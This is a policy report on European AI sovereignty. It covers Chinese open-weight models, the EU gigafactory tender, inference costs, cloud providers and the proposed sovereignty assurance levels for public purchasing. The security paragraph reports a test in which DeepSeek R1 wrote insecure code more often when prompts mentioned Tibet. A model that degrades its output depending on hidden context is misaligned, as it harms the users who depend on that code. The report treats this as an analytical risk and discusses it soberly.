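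Censorship is a concern with Chinese models, both in the apps that serve them and in the models themselves. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's own app has deleted answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre after starting to write them. A European host can avoid the app's filter by running the model itself, but the model will still have habits it learned in training, such as repeating the official Chinese position on Taiwan. In 2025 the US company Perplexity collected about 40,000 prompts on topics that China censors and retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer them. This shows that outsiders can remove much of the censorship they know about, but that doing so takes a lot of work. A school using such a model for history lessons would need to do that work or rely on somebody who had.

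Security risks also differ between the app and the weights. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data, but that objection does not apply to a copy on a server in Milan. A hidden flaw in the weights, however, is present in every copy. CrowdStrike, a US security company, asked R1 to write code and found serious weaknesses in 19% of the results. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. The test covered an old model and does not show how current ones behave, but it gives a power company reason to test a model with its own prompts before letting it write control software.

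Using Chinese models also creates a new dependence, though a milder one than renting a US service. No one in China can switch off a downloaded copy, and the user can change to another developer's model. But Chinese companies can withhold the weights of new models, as Alibaba did in 2025 with Qwen3-Max, which it sold only as a service. Reiners notes that the EU now regards China as a "systemic rival" and has passed or proposed several laws to protect European markets from it. An office that adopts Qwen should therefore plan to get its next model elsewhere, in case China stops supplying them or Europe restricts Chinese models.

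A well-tested Chinese model on a European server is a reasonable choice for summaries that a clerk reads before sending. It is harder to defend for software that acts unsupervised in a power grid, but so is a US model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

### The turn towards industry in 2026

In her September 2025 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen said that "European AI is crucial for our independence" and promised heavy investment in AI gigafactories (very large data centres for training and running advanced models), according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. A year later, she emphasised something else.

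The change began with private briefings. On 4 September 2026 Snabe told the 27 commissioners at a seminar that using AI to raise productivity mattered more than racing to build the best models. One of the Commission's own AI experts had given their chiefs of staff a similar briefing a week earlier. This account comes from *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on Politico's reporting. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that von der Leyen said in her speech on 16 September that Europe need not develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". She still wanted European computing power, above all for national security. But she saw the real value of AI in the economy, where good industrial data could produce what Ströbele Romero renders as tailor-made industrial models.

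The case for this approach is that Europe's hospitals, factories and farms have data and know-how that US developers lack. A machine tool maker may gain more from an average model trained on 20 years of fault reports than from a far more capable one trained without them. Europe can also start this work at once, while a new frontier laboratory would need years to catch up with competitors that keep improving. Snabe says Europe has only 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial AI.

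Snabe's critics point to his interests. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software and had recently lobbied to weaken the AI Act, according to Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*. The Commission found no conflict of interest. He is unpaid, and while he is envoy he has suspended his seats on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of the US software company C3.ai, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Siemens would benefit if European factories used more AI, but the factories might benefit too, so the criticism is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it.

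The shift is also smaller than the speeches suggest. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* already urged companies to put "AI first" in October 2025. It also announced a Frontier AI Initiative, which still aims to strengthen Europe's ability to develop highly capable models, according to the OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026). The tender for the gigafactories was still open in November. Snabe's own blueprint calls for European models, a European chip design house, and an increase in the EU's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030.

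That last target also appears in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent call for more ambition. The paper warns that even if AI goes well, its wealth and strategic leverage will by default concentrate outside Europe. The strategy leaves out how to spread AI through the economy, so it does not directly contradict Snabe. The two camps agree on how much computing power Europe needs but disagree on what should come first.

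Who gets the value from AI depends on how much suppliers compete. If a factory can choose among several similar models, including free ones, no developer can charge much more than the cost of running them, and the factory keeps most of the gain. If only one or two US companies sell a model that can do the job, they can raise the price and take much of the gain. Von der Leyen's claim is therefore more convincing for work that open-weight models can do well enough than for work that requires a frontier model.

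In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), Cristina Caffarra of the EuroStack Industry Initiative calls it dangerous to let European factories integrate US frontier models. She also rejects the idea that losing those models would be fatal, which she attributes to *Europe 2031*, a widely read scenario in which Europe's economy collapses after the continent falls behind in AI. She mainly objects that if Europeans believe they must have the latest US models, they will offer almost anything for them, including cheap energy and quick permits for the hyperscalers. Her warning also applies to Snabe's plan, because a programme to put AI in every factory could leave thousands of firms renting the same few US models.

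### Withheld access and lost skills

The export order gave supporters of European training their strongest example, because a letter to one company was enough to cut Europe off from Fable 5. The EU has since asked Washington for guaranteed access and received no promise. Caudron, who wrote after the order, still argues that no superpower can use AI to dominate others without bringing down the whole world order. That may be true, but a superpower can cut off access to a model without attempting domination.

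A European model would help a hospital that lost a US AI service only if it offered something that downloaded models did not. The hospital could switch to Qwen or gpt-oss the same day, so a weaker European model would add little as a fallback. It would be worth having if it handled Estonian or Maltese better, if the hospital needed to know what was in the training data, or if US and Chinese companies stopped releasing open weights. No European model has reached the frontier, so none could replace the most capable models. Europeans also train on Nvidia chips, which a government determined to hold Europe back could restrict instead of models.

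The argument about skills is harder to answer. Nicole Lemke, who studies AI policy at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise builds on itself as developers gain skills, attract people and get better at testing AI systems. She thinks Europe needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep its advantages in applied AI, but does not need to win the race to build ever larger models. People who have only fine-tuned models have not had to work out why a training run on 4,000 chips went wrong in its third week, or which mixture of data made a model worse at arithmetic. Regulators need people with experience of training large models to judge what developers tell them.

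People with those skills can also leave Europe. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned that Europe risked sending highly qualified workers abroad while paying high prices for imported AI, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). Mistral employs many such people, but it is a single company that could be sold, and it does not have to explain to governments how it trains its models.

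Maintaining the skills to train models would cost much less than competing at the frontier. If a European public laboratory employed 100 engineers at €200,000 a year each, salaries would cost €20 million a year. One training run of DeepSeek-V3's size each year would take 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost €5.6 million at €2 an hour. If experiments used four times as many chip-hours as that run, computing would cost €28 million a year in total, and the laboratory €48 million. That is more than OpenEuroLLM's entire three-year budget, but less than the estimated cost of a full fork of PyTorch. Doubling the salaries to compete with US offers would raise the total to €68 million a year.

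For that money Europe would get a team that could train a larger model if developers stopped releasing open weights, and a fairly capable public model each year whose training data anyone could inspect. It would not get a substitute for Mythos. To get a model that capable, Europe would have to either pay for a frontier laboratory, which might not catch up, or persuade a foreign government to guarantee access.

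## Computing capacity and the pull of the large clouds

European laboratories need chips to train models, and the offices that use those models need chips to run them. The EU wants to supply both groups from a few very large sites of its own. These sites will need customers as well as money and electricity, and most European customers already buy their AI through the large cloud companies.

### AI Factories and Gigafactories

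The EU buys its largest computers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body in Luxembourg whose board consists of the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. Its budget includes €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, and national governments match that amount, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). It has deployed 12 supercomputers. The most powerful one for AI, JUPITER, is equivalent to about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip that planners now use as a unit for comparing sites with different chips.

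EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, an investment of €2.6 billion. An AI Factory gives researchers, start-ups and small companies time on a public supercomputer, often free of charge, and specialist help in using it.

The planned AI Gigafactories are meant to be much larger, and private consortia will pay for most of them. EuroHPC JU estimates that each will cost at least €4–5 billion. Governments will commit in advance to buying computing time for five years, so investors can count on part of the revenue. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for seven sites, each built in two phases.

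| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, each | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money for the first phase, each | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size after expansion, each | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Further EU money, each | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

A medium site would therefore open at about the size of JUPITER. The often-quoted figure of 75,000 chips applies only to the second phase, which, like most of the money, depends on the EU's next long-term budget, from 2028. The €10 billion reported in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) is the most the EU would contribute across both phases, plus an equal national share. So far the EU has committed €1 billion, as the European think tank Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind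 the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

EuroHPC JU opened the tender for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, and 18 member states have joined the purchase, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Before the extension, it planned to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open their sites, so the first sites may not be running until the second half of 2028.

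### One site in Texas and seven in Europe

In late October 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had the computing power of 764,000 H100s, according to *AI data centers updates* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres. The EU requires the seven gigafactories to have a combined total of at least 220,000 H100-equivalents at opening and at least 600,000 after expansion, so this one US site already exceeds the minimum for all seven.

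The finished sites would probably exceed these minimums. EuroHPC JU expects a full medium site to support 120 megawatts of computing equipment, and a large one 150. At Abilene, each megawatt supports about 1,240 H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. At that rate, a medium site could hold about 150,000 and a large one 185,000. Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, so the planned budgets of €4–5 billion would pay for a similar number, 150,000 to 190,000 at $1.15 to the euro. These are rough estimates, since Epoch AI and EuroHPC JU may convert chips to H100-equivalents differently.

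Even at that size, the gigafactories would fall further behind the largest US sites with every year of construction. The largest US site by power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can already draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity*, while the seven gigafactories would have a combined minimum of 930 megawatts. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will reach about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. A large gigafactory could open around the same time with less than 1% of that computing capacity.

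The gigafactories are therefore too small to match the US frontier, but they have ample capacity for Europe's public models. Running at 40% of peak speed, 25,000 H100s could repeat the larger Apertus model's training run in about a week. The consortium would need other customers for the rest of the year.

### Why AI use leads customers to the hyperscalers

*How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that building more computing capacity could deepen Europe's dependence. Frederike Kaltheuner advises governments and funders on AI policy, and Leevi Saari researches the political economy of AI at the University of Amsterdam.

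Kaltheuner and Saari distinguish between training a model and running it, which is called inference. Europe's plans since 2025 have centred on training, which suits the supercomputers that governments already own. But offices that adopt AI mostly need inference, with answers within seconds, all day, from servers close to their users. Kaltheuner and Saari use the term "handover blindness" for planning where a model will be trained while ignoring the private clouds that will run it afterwards.

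The most capable models are proprietary, and their developers sell them largely through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also supply much of the developers' funding and chips. Even SAP's "sovereign" service, OpenAI for Germany, runs on Microsoft's cloud. Each office that adopts one of these models therefore adds to the three companies' revenue.

European clouds can usually offer only open-weight models. To serve a large one, they have to reserve enough chips to keep it in memory even when no one is using it. In June 2026 most offered small, old or compressed models. The largest at IONOS, a German provider, was a Llama model from mid-2024. France's Scaleway offered the most advanced model, which had been near the frontier in late 2025.

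A European cloud that wants to catch up has to buy chips before it knows whether customers will come, and customers have little reason to come until it offers better models. Hyperscalers take a much smaller risk because they already have customers and can use idle chips for their own work. European data centres built for inference therefore tend to look for one customer large enough to fill them, often a US AI company.

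This account of the market in June is convincing, but the tender published a month later addresses part of the problem. Under it, governments will receive half of the computing time they buy at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, as ready-to-use services, such as hosted models for public administrations. Most of the rest is for managed platforms on which developers build, train and run their own models. Public money will therefore pay for inference too, though probably not before 2028.

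### DeepL's move to Amazon

DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained its own models and ran them on its own servers, which was a major selling point for customers who cared about privacy. In April 2026 it told its paying customers that it was starting a partnership with Amazon Web Services and would no longer process data exclusively on its own servers. Many people saw this as a betrayal of Europe.

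Kaltheuner and Saari see commercial reasons instead, some of which they infer from DeepL's situation. Multinational companies want the same service everywhere, and DeepL was moving into live voice translation, where distance adds a noticeable delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between southern Sweden, where DeepL has a data centre, and Sydney takes at least 160 milliseconds, not counting the translation itself. DeepL could have built data centres on several continents, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors might have objected to the debt needed to build them. Amazon also runs an online marketplace where companies can buy DeepL through their existing accounts.

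The DeepL case supports only part of Kaltheuner and Saari's argument. DeepL had its own models, its own servers and plenty of customers, so neither a lack of demand nor the appeal of proprietary US models can explain its decision. It lacked a global presence, which a gigafactory in Germany would not have provided. DeepL's reasons also matter much less for a European town hall, whose users are all nearby. A public buyer could reasonably insist that DeepL process its texts only on DeepL's own European servers, so that US authorities could not order Amazon to hand them over.

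### The cost of an idle server

The cost of inference depends heavily on how busy the servers are:

c = H / (T × u)

Here c is the cost per million tokens, H is the hourly cost of the server, T is the number of tokens, in millions, that the server can produce per hour at full load, and u is the share of that capacity in use.

In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that a server with eight Nvidia chips in its own service produced an average of about 14,800 tokens a second while writing answers, or 53.3 million an hour. At the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed, the server cost $16 an hour. The table treats DeepSeek's average as full load and leaves out the separate servers that read the users' requests.

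| Share of capacity in use | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7 million | $1.50 |
| 50% | 26.6 million | $0.60 |
| 70% | 37.3 million | $0.43 |
| 100% | 53.3 million | $0.30 |

A provider whose server is 20% busy pays three and a half times as much per token as one with the same chips and software whose server is 70% busy. If the market price were $0.60 per million tokens, the busier provider would earn $0.17 on every million and the other would lose $0.90.

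A cloud that served only public offices could easily end up with its servers busy about 20% of the time. Most offices are open for about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so even constant use during those hours would keep a server busy only 24% of the time. To raise that share, the provider needs customers in other time zones or work that can wait until night, such as transcribing archives. DeepSeek gave some of its servers to its own researchers at night, and the hyperscalers can do the same.

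Electricity prices matter much less. They can be two or three times as high in Europe as in the United States and China, according to a Commission analysis that BTW Media cites. Suppose an eight-chip server uses 12 kilowatts, including cooling. Its electricity costs $0.72 an hour at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2.16 at 18 cents. The difference is 9% of the server's $16 hourly cost, and an increase in use from 20% to 22% would offset it.

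Finding enough work for an efficient installation is harder. DeepSeek spread its model across 18 servers for writing answers and another four for reading requests, with 176 chips in total. At $2 per chip per hour, these would cost about $3.1 million a year. A provider with fewer chips can run the same model, but less efficiently. To keep the 18 writing servers 20% busy with summaries of 300 tokens each, a provider would need about 15 million summaries a day, the number needed if each of a million clerks requested 15.

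Models that reason at length and agents that work for hours on a task use far more tokens than that, so demand could grow quickly. But for ordinary office work, a few shared installations could serve all of Europe, while a separate one in every country would stand idle most of the time.

### Who will fill the gigafactories

Public purchases will use only a small part of each gigafactory's capacity. In the first phase, the EU and national governments are expected to spend at least €200 million at a medium site over five years, or €40 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 23 million hours a year, roughly 10% of what 25,000 chips can provide. For a large site, the share would be about 13%. The true share could be lower, because managed services cost more than bare chip time, or higher, because EuroHPC JU expects a large discount. In either case, the consortium would have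 to sell most of its capacity to other customers.

Under the tender, bidders may sign up global cloud companies, including hyperscalers, as anchor customers, meaning large customers that commit early. A company controlled from within the EU must lead the facility, and qualified staff must run it from inside the EU. EuroHPC JU also expects, but does not strictly require, bidders to plan for European-controlled software that should be running by the fourth year after opening. The services that anchor customers run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, but the site must still screen the people who use them.

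Open Future notes that the companies with enough demand to make these sites viable probably include the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. It also questions the decision to build such large sites, because they steer European AI towards models that need them.

Rent from hyperscalers would help finance a facility that Europeans control and could later use themselves. But if Microsoft rented most of a site for ten years, little of it would be free in a crisis. Governments that need the chips for an exceptionally large job get priority only on a "best-efforts basis".

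### Nvidia and the newer clouds

Most of the gigafactories' chips will probably come from Nvidia, whoever the customers are. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all US companies, so that bidders can get the chips they need. BTW Media points out that such letters do not fix prices, quantities or delivery dates.

Nvidia wants more European customers because a handful of US companies account for most of its data-centre sales, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are all developing chips of their own. Kaltheuner and Saari explain that Nvidia therefore supports neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London. It invests in them, gives them priority for its latest chips and guarantees some of their demand through binding purchase commitments. Because of these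 commitments, neoclouds face less of the risk that stops other European clouds from buying chips.

Many of these companies nevertheless supply US technology firms. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to rent $17.4 billion worth of capacity from Nebius at a data centre in New Jersey.

Mistral is also building its own data centres with Nvidia's support instead of expanding on Scaleway's cloud. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a site south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply that each chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the site would have about 35,000 H100-equivalents, more than a medium gigafactory would have at opening. Like the hyperscalers, Mistral can use spare inference capacity to train its own models.

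The neoclouds and Mistral give Europeans more suppliers, some of them European-owned. But they all depend on Nvidia, which decides who gets its newest chips first and can favour the companies it has invested in.

### What the Chips Act 2.0 could change, and when

The EU's first Chips Act (2023) led companies and governments to announce about €80 billion of investment, of which about €52 billion is going ahead, according to the European Commission. Most of it went into chips for cars and industry, and none of the new factories makes leading AI chips. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen the European industry, diversify supply and increase demand for chips within Europe. The target date for adoption is the second quarter of 2027, as Barczentewicz notes in *Build AI, Don’t Block Access* (2026).

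A law adopted in 2027 would come too late for the gigafactories' first chips, because a new chip factory usually takes three years or more to build. TSMC and its partners began building one in Dresden in August 2024 and planned to start production in late 2027, but the factory would make only less advanced chips for cars and industry. Intel cancelled a more advanced factory in Magdeburg in 2025, although Germany had promised the company almost €10 billion.

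The new act could help chip designers sooner, since a European company can design an AI chip and have it made in Taiwan. The company would need a large first customer, and a gigafactory could be one. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to introduce European chips in the second phase if the chips are competitive. Using them would reduce Europe's reliance on Nvidia but not on TSMC, and customers would avoid them if PyTorch ran badly on them.

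### Gaia-X, a federation without customers

Europe's previous large attempt at an independent cloud, Gaia-X, offered providers no guaranteed customers. France and Germany presented it in 2020. Its founders planned for existing providers to follow common rules so that customers could combine their services and move data between them, a more modest aim than the European rival to Amazon that much of the press expected. The association behind Gaia-X wrote technical specifications and created labels for services that met them.

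Gaia-X also admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei as members, though it reserved its board seats for Europeans. Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021 because it thought the project was reinforcing the market leaders' position.

Some of Gaia-X's work has lasted, including in Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry. But its label gave ministries little reason to change supplier and did not help providers pay for servers. European clouds lost market share until 2022 and have not recovered it. The gigafactory programme does more for providers because it includes purchase commitments from governments. But the EU still has to decide how large a role the hyperscalers should play in a project meant to reduce dependence on them.

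### Ownership rules or guaranteed customers

Some European providers want governments to exclude their US competitors from part of the market. In a March 2026 letter coordinated by the trade association CISPE, 25 chief executives of European cloud companies asked the EU for ownership rules, reserved shares of public purchasing and the exclusion of providers subject to foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders.

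Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argues against such rules in his brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank. Numerous companies and individuals fund the centre, which says that they include firms with interests on both sides of the ideas it publishes and that most of the money comes without conditions. He wrote in May 2026, before the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, so he was responding to the strictest demands rather than the text now under negotiation.

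Barczentewicz argues that advanced computing capacity is scarce and that Europeans own little of the best capacity. He cites a ranking by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which rates companies that rent out AI chips on how reliably and efficiently their clusters work. Nebius, Scaleway and Luxembourg's Gcore are the only EU companies in the top three tiers. Only one of the four providers that won a Commission contract for sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million, is in those tiers.

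Europe cannot quickly build more capacity, because the supply of advanced chips, memory and packaging will be tight until at least the end of 2027. AI developers have also reserved much of the existing capacity through long contracts. If a rule stopped Europeans from using US clouds, they would have to compete for the remaining capacity. Businesses that lost access to Claude or GPT would suffer most. SemiAnalysis estimates that the productivity gains from such models can be five to ten times what users pay for the tokens.

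Barczentewicz also doubts that European ownership gives the promised protection. In *King v. OVH*, a Canadian order required a French company to produce data it held in the EU.

His argument is strong for the most demanding users, such as a laboratory that wants to train a large model in 2027. Customers also seem willing to pay for the best models. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion in late 2025 and had passed $44 billion by the following spring, even though anyone could download an open-weight model for free. This counts against Kaltheuner and Saari's remark that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier.

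The argument is weaker for most public offices. Barczentewicz accepts that a rule requiring European locations might cost little for adapting or running smaller open-weight models. The SemiAnalysis ranking covers clusters of AI chips, so it is a poor guide to the general cloud services in the €180 million contract. Barczentewicz also considers what Europeans would lose by giving up US models, but not the possibility that the US government would block their access, as it did less than a month later. The sovereignty grades in the Commission's proposal apply only to public purchasing, so private companies could still buy from any supplier.

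Ownership rules and guaranteed purchases would both help European clouds by keeping their servers busier. They differ mainly in who pays. Under an ownership rule, a ministry might have to buy from a cloud using 20% of its server capacity and pay the higher price from its own budget. With a guarantee, governments pay for a fixed amount of computing time, and nobody loses access to a US service. Barczentewicz recommends pooling demand around capable providers in the EU, which is close to a guarantee.

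Guaranteed purchases lower the cost per token only if government offices use the capacity that governments buy. Suppose a European cloud is 20% busy and governments commit to buying another 30% of its capacity. If offices use that capacity, the cost falls from $1.50 to $0.60 per million tokens. If they don't, the cloud still gets paid, but the cost stays at $1.50 per million tokens used, and taxpayers cover part of it.

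Governments should therefore begin with services that offices already use, such as translation and transcription, and buy them from existing European clouds instead of waiting for the gigafactories. The EU's first €100 million for a single medium site would pay for the chips in five installations like DeepSeek's for more than seven years, though staff and software would cost extra. Those installations could run open-weight models but not Claude or GPT, so they would suit only tasks that open-weight models can do well enough.

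## Deciding which public tasks need sovereign systems

A European cloud with an open-weight model often costs more than a US service or does less, so governments have to decide which public tasks justify choosing the European option. EU institutions have put most of their effort into grading suppliers, but a grade helps a public body only if it knows what its task needs.

### Five tests that often disagree

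There are five common reasons for keeping a public task off ordinary commercial services, and each suggests a test:

- Sensitive data: how much harm would follow if an outsider, including a foreign government, read it?
- Interruption: who would suffer if the service stopped for a day or a month?
- Coercive power: does the system help the state to fine, investigate or refuse money to people, who cannot choose a different state?
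- Conflict of interest: does the office tax, regulate or investigate its own supplier?
- Difficulty of leaving: how much would it cost to change supplier in five years?

The test of coercive power is the least obvious. If a supplier updates the model behind a benefits check, different people may come under suspicion without any decision by an official or parliament. The benefits office therefore needs to know when the model changed and be able to explain its results to a judge.

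The ratings below are rough judgements about four invented systems.

| Task | Sensitive data | Harm from interruption | Coercive power | Conflict of interest | Difficulty of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warnings | Low | Very high | None | None | Medium |
| Search tool for sealed adoption files | Very high | Low | None | None | Low |
| Parking-permit assistant | Mostly low | Low | Low | None | Low at first |
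| Detection of tax fraud | Very high | Low for a few weeks | High | Yes, if the supplier pays tax there | High |

Flood warnings contain nothing secret but must never stop, so a US cloud with a well-tested European fallback could serve them better than a single European cloud. For the adoption files, confidentiality matters more than continuity, because a month without the search tool would do little harm but a leak could ruin lives. Averaging each task's ratings for confidentiality and continuity would give both tasks a middling score and hide their different needs.

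Conflicts of interest and difficulty leaving a supplier also have different remedies. An office can resolve a conflict of interest by choosing any supplier it does not oversee, even another US company. How hard it is to leave a supplier depends more on how the office builds the system than on the supplier's nationality, and the difficulty often grows unnoticed. A parking assistant that starts by answering questions may hold all of the town's permits, rules and payment records after five years.

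### A stalled certificate and an eight-part score

In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA to design a single European security certificate for cloud services, known as the EUCS. France wanted the top grade to exclude providers subject to non-EU law, as its own SecNumCloud certificate does. Under SecNumCloud, a single non-EU shareholder can own at most 24% of a provider, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. The Netherlands, Ireland and several other countries objected to excluding US clouds. A 2024 draft dropped the exclusion, France protested, and the EU has still not adopted the certificate.

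The dispute lasted so long partly because it combined security with exposure to foreign law. The Commission now wants the EUCS to cover security and a separate law to cover sovereignty.

The European Commission first tested sovereignty grades on its own purchases. Under its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, it grades services from 0 to 4 on eight criteria: strategic control, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security and environmental sustainability. A bid must reach a minimum grade on every criterion, and a weighted score then helps rank the bids that qualify. Supply chain counts for 20% of the score, law for 10% and environmental sustainability for 5%. Without the minimum grades, a provider fully exposed to foreign law would lose at most 10% of the maximum score for that exposure.

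In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts under this framework to Scaleway, Germany's STACKIT, and groups led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom and Belgium's Proximus. The Proximus group includes S3NS, which the French defence firm Thales set up with Google and which runs Google's cloud software. The Commission concluded that sovereignty grades work in practice. But the contracts are worth at most €180 million over six years, or about 0.05% of the European cloud market each year, which is too small to show that European providers could serve every ministry and hospital.

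### Four levels of assurance

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed similar grades for the whole public sector. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four Union assurance levels, an idea that Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces to SecNumCloud. The table summarises the criteria in the Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

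| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner | Allowed | Allowed, if safeguards prevent foreign access, shut-offs and sanctions | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
| Staff and support | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires them | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
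| Customer data | In the EU, unless the customer decides otherwise | Same as level 1, and no training of foreign AI | Same as level 2 | Sensitive data always in the EU; no training of foreign AI |
| Foreign software | No general restriction | Audits of security-relevant code and a plan for replacing it | Same as level 2 | No foreign control over its development |
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor, every year | An independent auditor, every year | An independent auditor, every year |

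Foreign-owned providers at levels 1 to 3 must also show that their home country does not require them to report software flaws to its government before the flaws are known to have been exploited. Chinese law requires such early reports, so the rule would probably exclude Chinese clouds even at level 1. Levels 2 to 4 also require a security certificate, but providers can use national certificates until the EUCS exists.

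Although the criteria don't cover hardware, the level 4 rule on software, read literally, excludes almost any cloud that runs AI on Nvidia chips. The rule bars foreign companies from controlling the design or maintenance of the software, and Nvidia controls CUDA. PyTorch could also be a problem because Meta's staff do so much of the work on it. A separate rule for open-source software requires only that the provider block remote tampering, but the proposal does not say whether meeting that rule is enough. Unless the negotiators settle this, level 4 may be more suitable for archives than for AI services.

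The levels also apply only to cloud services, not to AI models or to software that a public body runs on its own servers. The European Commission estimates that about 70% of the public sector's uses of computing still run on public bodies' own servers.

### Who grades the task

Member states, rather than individual bodies such as tax offices, would set the levels. Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, each state would assess which public activities help to preserve public order, looking at sectors such as health, energy and public administration, and at areas such as defence, policing and justice. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity it identified. The rest of the public sector would need at least level 1.

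Governments would have to weigh the sensitivity of the data and the consequences of foreign access to it or an interruption in service. They would also consider risks to people's rights, which covers part of the test of coercive power. The article on risk assessments does not mention conflicts of interest or the difficulty of leaving a provider.

This leaves governments wide discretion, because "public order" is vague and two countries could grade the same task differently. The Commission would write a common method, review the results and overrule any level it considered inappropriate. That would reduce the differences but give the Commission a say over national defence and policing systems, which some governments are likely to resist.

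The exceptions give individual buyers more freedom than the vague wording does. A public body could ignore the required level if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender had failed within the past year, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The proposal sets no threshold for that cost, so a ministry that wanted to keep its US supplier could argue that a 20% higher price was disproportionate, even if another ministry accepted the same premium.

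Checks on the providers have a similar weakness. A provider chooses and pays its auditor, although the auditor must be independent and its fee cannot depend on the result. The authority in the country where the provider has its main EU establishment then decides whether to recognise the service. For the large US companies, that country would often be Ireland or Luxembourg, which have much to lose if those companies leave. Other countries could object, and the Commission would settle disputes that the authorities could not.

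### Bonus points and open source

For "innovative" cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to consider "Union added value". Bidders would gain points for using European software, research results and hardware, and for strengthening European supply. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

The proposal says that this criterion must not decide who wins, but any criterion that carries points can. Suppose a US bid earns 92 of the other 105 points and a European bid earns 80. If the European bid gets 14 points for added value and the US bid gets 1, the European bid wins by 94 to 93. The criterion could therefore outweigh a considerable, but not very large, difference in quality or price.

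The preference for open source is much weaker. The relevant article has "open source first" in its heading, but it only requires the EU and its member states to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking security, function and total cost into account. An earlier version of the plan would have made buyers compare open-source and proprietary products in each tender. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, still mentions an obligation to make this comparison, but no article contains one, so a town could probably renew its Microsoft contract without looking at LibreOffice and not break any rule.

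All of this could change, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the assurance levels will be one of the main points of conflict. The institutions aim to finish by the end of 2027, and the Commission expects the rules to take effect in early 2029. Public bodies that had to change supplier would get up to 12 months, so some might not move until 2030.

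### The parking assistant and the fraud model

Suppose a town wants an assistant that answers questions about parking permits and checks whether applications are complete. It handles names, addresses and number plates. If it stops working, clerks can issue permits themselves. The member state would have little reason to put this task on its public-order list, so level 1 would apply, and the town could use a US model hosted in an EU data centre.

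Two details complicate this easy case. Applications for disabled parking may contain medical certificates, which are far more sensitive than a number plate. Having a clerk read these instead of the assistant would cost much less than moving the whole service to a higher level. Clerks may also forget how to do the work themselves. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, warns that institutions could gradually lose the ability to work without the systems they adopt. The town could check for this by having clerks work without the assistant one afternoon a month.

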